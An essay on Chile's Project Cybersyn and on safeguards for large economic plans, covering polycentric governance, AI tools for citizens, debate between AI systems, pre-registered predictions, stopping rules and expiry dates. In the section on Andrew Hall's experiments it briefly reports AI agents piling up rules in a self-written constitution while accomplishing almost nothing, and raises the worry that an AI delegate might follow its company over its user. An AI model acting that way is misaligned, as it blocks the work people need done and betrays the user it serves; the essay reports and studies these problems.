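Project Cybersyn was meant to help manage much of Chile's economy, but it lasted less than two years. Salvador Allende, who became president in 1970, wanted to bring about socialism by constitutional means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, and it needed a way to manage them. In *Project Cybersyn*, Medina describes how Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old official, recruited Stafford Beer, a British expert in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

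Beer's design had four parts. Factories would send daily production figures to the capital by telex, a network for typed messages. A statistical program would compare each new figure with earlier ones and estimate whether a fall was a brief dip or the start of a trend. It would alert the factory first, and inform higher officials only if the factory failed to solve the problem within a set time. An economic simulator would let the government try out policies, and an operations room would display the information to decision-makers.

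The team had time on only one mainframe computer, but it found 400 unused telex machines in storage and used them to build the network. It also got the statistical program running. By May 1973 the project covered about 27 per cent of the nationalised industries. The simulator never got past the experimental stage, and designers had to draw the operations room's charts by hand.

Shalizi (2022), in notes also titled *Project Cybersyn*, concludes from Medina's book that the statistical program failed at its main task because its warnings arrived too late to prevent problems. Staff also abandoned the rule meant to protect the factories' independence. When they noticed a problem, they alerted the factory and the central officials at the same time.

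The telex network proved more useful. In October 1972 truck owners who opposed the government began a national strike that involved about 40,000 drivers. The government could call on about 200 loyal trucks. Officials used the network, which carried roughly 2,000 messages a day, to find out which roads were open and where people needed fuel and raw materials. This helped the government survive, although the strike ended only after a political compromise that brought military officers into the cabinet.

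*Networked Information and Industrial Output* (Edwards, 2026) estimates that the strike cut industrial output by about 9 per cent. Four sectors that the government prioritised beat a model's predictions by 17 index points on average. Picking four of the twenty sectors at random would produce an advantage at least that large about one time in ten, so luck could explain it. The better results also came from sectors with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and help from the army. Food and drink, which needed more coordination, gained no measurable protection.

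A military coup on 11 September 1973 ended the government and the project, so nobody knows how well a finished Cybersyn would have worked. Chile was also suffering from high inflation, American financial pressure and political violence, any of which could have made even a good system fail. The strike is not a fair test of Cybersyn either, since officials coordinated the trucks without the statistical program, and Shalizi thinks telegrams would have worked just as well.

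Even if Cybersyn had been finished, it would mainly have been a warning system. It could have alerted officials that a textile mill's output was falling, but it would not have calculated how much cloth the mill should make. Its success would therefore have done little to settle the debate about planning without markets.

The same statistical program would now run easily on a phone. An AI system could also query the mill about why output had fallen and look for another supplier. But if the mill's budget depended on its reports, its manager would have the same reason to falsify them as a Soviet factory director.

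### Using AI without imposing one plan

During the strike, the telex network helped people in different places act together. AI could similarly help local bodies coordinate while still making their own decisions. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied such arrangements, known as polycentric governance, in which several partly independent bodies have overlapping authority. For example, village irrigation groups, a regional water authority and a national court might all have some authority over the same river. Sharing authority this way makes it easier to use local knowledge and harder for one mistake to spread everywhere.

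In the 1970s Ostrom and her colleagues compared American police forces. In similar neighbourhoods, small departments generally served residents at least as well as large ones, but large organisations were better suited to specialised work such as running crime laboratories. Her later research in Nepal found that irrigation systems run by farmers tended to produce more food and share water more fairly than those run by the government. Nobody had assigned the systems at random, so some of the difference may come from where farmers chose to organise.

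Overlapping authority leads to more meetings and disputes, and a village upstream can still take too much water. AI could make coordination easier by showing every village how a proposed canal would affect it. Poor villages would need help paying for tools as good as their richer neighbours'.

### AI tools for citizens

A council can't sensibly accept or reject part of a national plan unless it can examine the plan for itself. AI tools could help councils, unions and citizens do that, though the evidence is thin. In May 2025 the British government reported that its AI tool Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation into nearly the same themes as officials had. Earlier that year, almost 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, cast more than a million votes on one another's ideas for the area's future, and AI helped summarise the results. Neither exercise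 tested whether it led to better decisions.

The political economist Andrew Hall proposes a much larger programme in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*. He wants AI to give voters and officials better information, and he wants each citizen to have an AI delegate that could follow council meetings, comment on proposed rules and suggest how to vote. He also wants to put AI companies under binding rules that they can't rewrite on their own.

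Hall's own small experiments mostly revealed problems. In Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because the models could read a lot from the party's website but little from established newspapers. An AI system matched professional advisers quite well on shareholder votes, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse its recommendation. AI agents that did repetitive work were more likely to start complaining in Marxist terms. When Hall asked a group of agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing of substance done.

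Hall regards these as design problems and wants to work on them where mistakes do little harm, such as school board meetings. This is a sensible way to start, but an agent that can follow a school board might still misunderstand a plan for a whole economy. A delegate may also not help a citizen who wants to complain about the company that runs it. Hall therefore wants technical guarantees that would reveal whether a delegate was following its user's instructions or the company's.

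### Competing plans and recorded predictions

Before choosing a plan, a government could ask AI systems from different companies to write competing plans and criticise one another's. This could expose errors that one system had missed. In a related 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two AI systems argued for different answers to a question about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help.

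Those questions had known answers, whereas the choice of a tax system depends partly on values. Rival systems can also share errors, even if they come from different companies. And ministers may combine the popular parts of two plans into a third that neither system has checked.

A government could also publish its predictions before it adopts a plan. For example, it might say it expects unemployment to be below 6 per cent after two years and will treat anything above 8 per cent as a failure. This would make it harder for the plan's supporters to redefine success later.

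Some evidence for this comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) reviewed large American trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. After researchers had to register in advance what they would measure, only 2 of 25 trials did. Other changes may explain part of the drop, but registration makes it harder to search for a favourable result and present it as what the trial set out to test.

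A published prediction can become a target that officials try to meet regardless of the harm. An oil crisis might make a good plan look like a failure. An AI system could help by estimating what would have happened without the plan, as long as the government recorded the method in advance.

### Stopping rules and expiry dates

Introducing a plan in stages limits the damage if it fails. Mexico did this with Progresa, which paid poor families if their children attended school and the family had regular health checks. In an evaluation that began in 1998, 320 villages received the payments about a year and a half before another 186. Enrolment rose in the first group compared with the second, and the programme survived a change of ruling party in 2000. Many parts of a sweeping plan would be harder to introduce in stages.

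Governments can also decide in advance what would make them stop a plan. In 2002, American researchers ended a trial of hormone treatment in more than 16,000 women about three years early, because the number of breast cancer cases had crossed a limit set beforehand.

Stopping rules can produce false alarms. Suppose a government checks a harmless plan every month for two years, and each check has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly signalling harm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 per cent. A stricter test with a 0.2 per cent chance of a false alarm each month would reduce this to about 5 per cent, but the government would take longer to notice real harm.

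Expiry dates make legislators reconsider a law that they might otherwise leave in force out of habit. Sometimes they renew it. In 2001 the US Congress passed tax cuts due to expire at the end of 2010. It extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent. A ten-year federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons did lapse in 2004. Neither outcome shows that the expiry date led to a better law. Expiry dates also make it harder for people to plan. Few people would build a house on land if the law that gave them ownership might lapse in five years.

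### When safeguards stop good plans

These safeguards can also delay or end plans that work, which is the most serious objection to them. In 2021 the United States temporarily increased its payments to families with children, and on one official measure child poverty fell to 5.2 per cent. After the increase and other pandemic aid ended, the rate rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022. Economists disagree about whether the increase was worth its cost, but it ended on its expiry date without anyone having to show that it had failed.

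Local independence can be harmful too. A country that refused to fight smallpox could have kept reinfecting its neighbours. Delay can make even a good plan nearly useless. The Controlled Materials Plan became compulsory only after most of the growth in munitions output had happened.

Several safeguards together can stop a large share of good plans. Suppose a plan has to pass six independent checks, each of which stops 10 per cent of good plans and 40 per cent of bad ones. Only 53 per cent of good plans would pass all six (0.9⁶), along with about 5 per cent of bad ones (0.6⁶).

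If a bad plan does as much harm as a good one does good, the six checks are worthwhile only when fewer than about 67 per cent of proposed plans are good. If a bad plan does ten times as much harm, that threshold rises to about 95 per cent. Better AI would weaken the case for using all six checks by raising the share of good plans, but the case would remain strong for plans that could do severe or permanent damage.

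A government doesn't need to use every safeguard for every plan. An expiry date suits an emergency measure, while a plan to close hospitals and sell the buildings needs a trial first.

Some good plans also depend on everyone taking part. If the healthiest regions leave a national health insurance scheme, the average cost for everyone else rises, and more regions may want to leave. An AI system could recalculate the premiums within seconds, but the remaining regions would still have to pay more.
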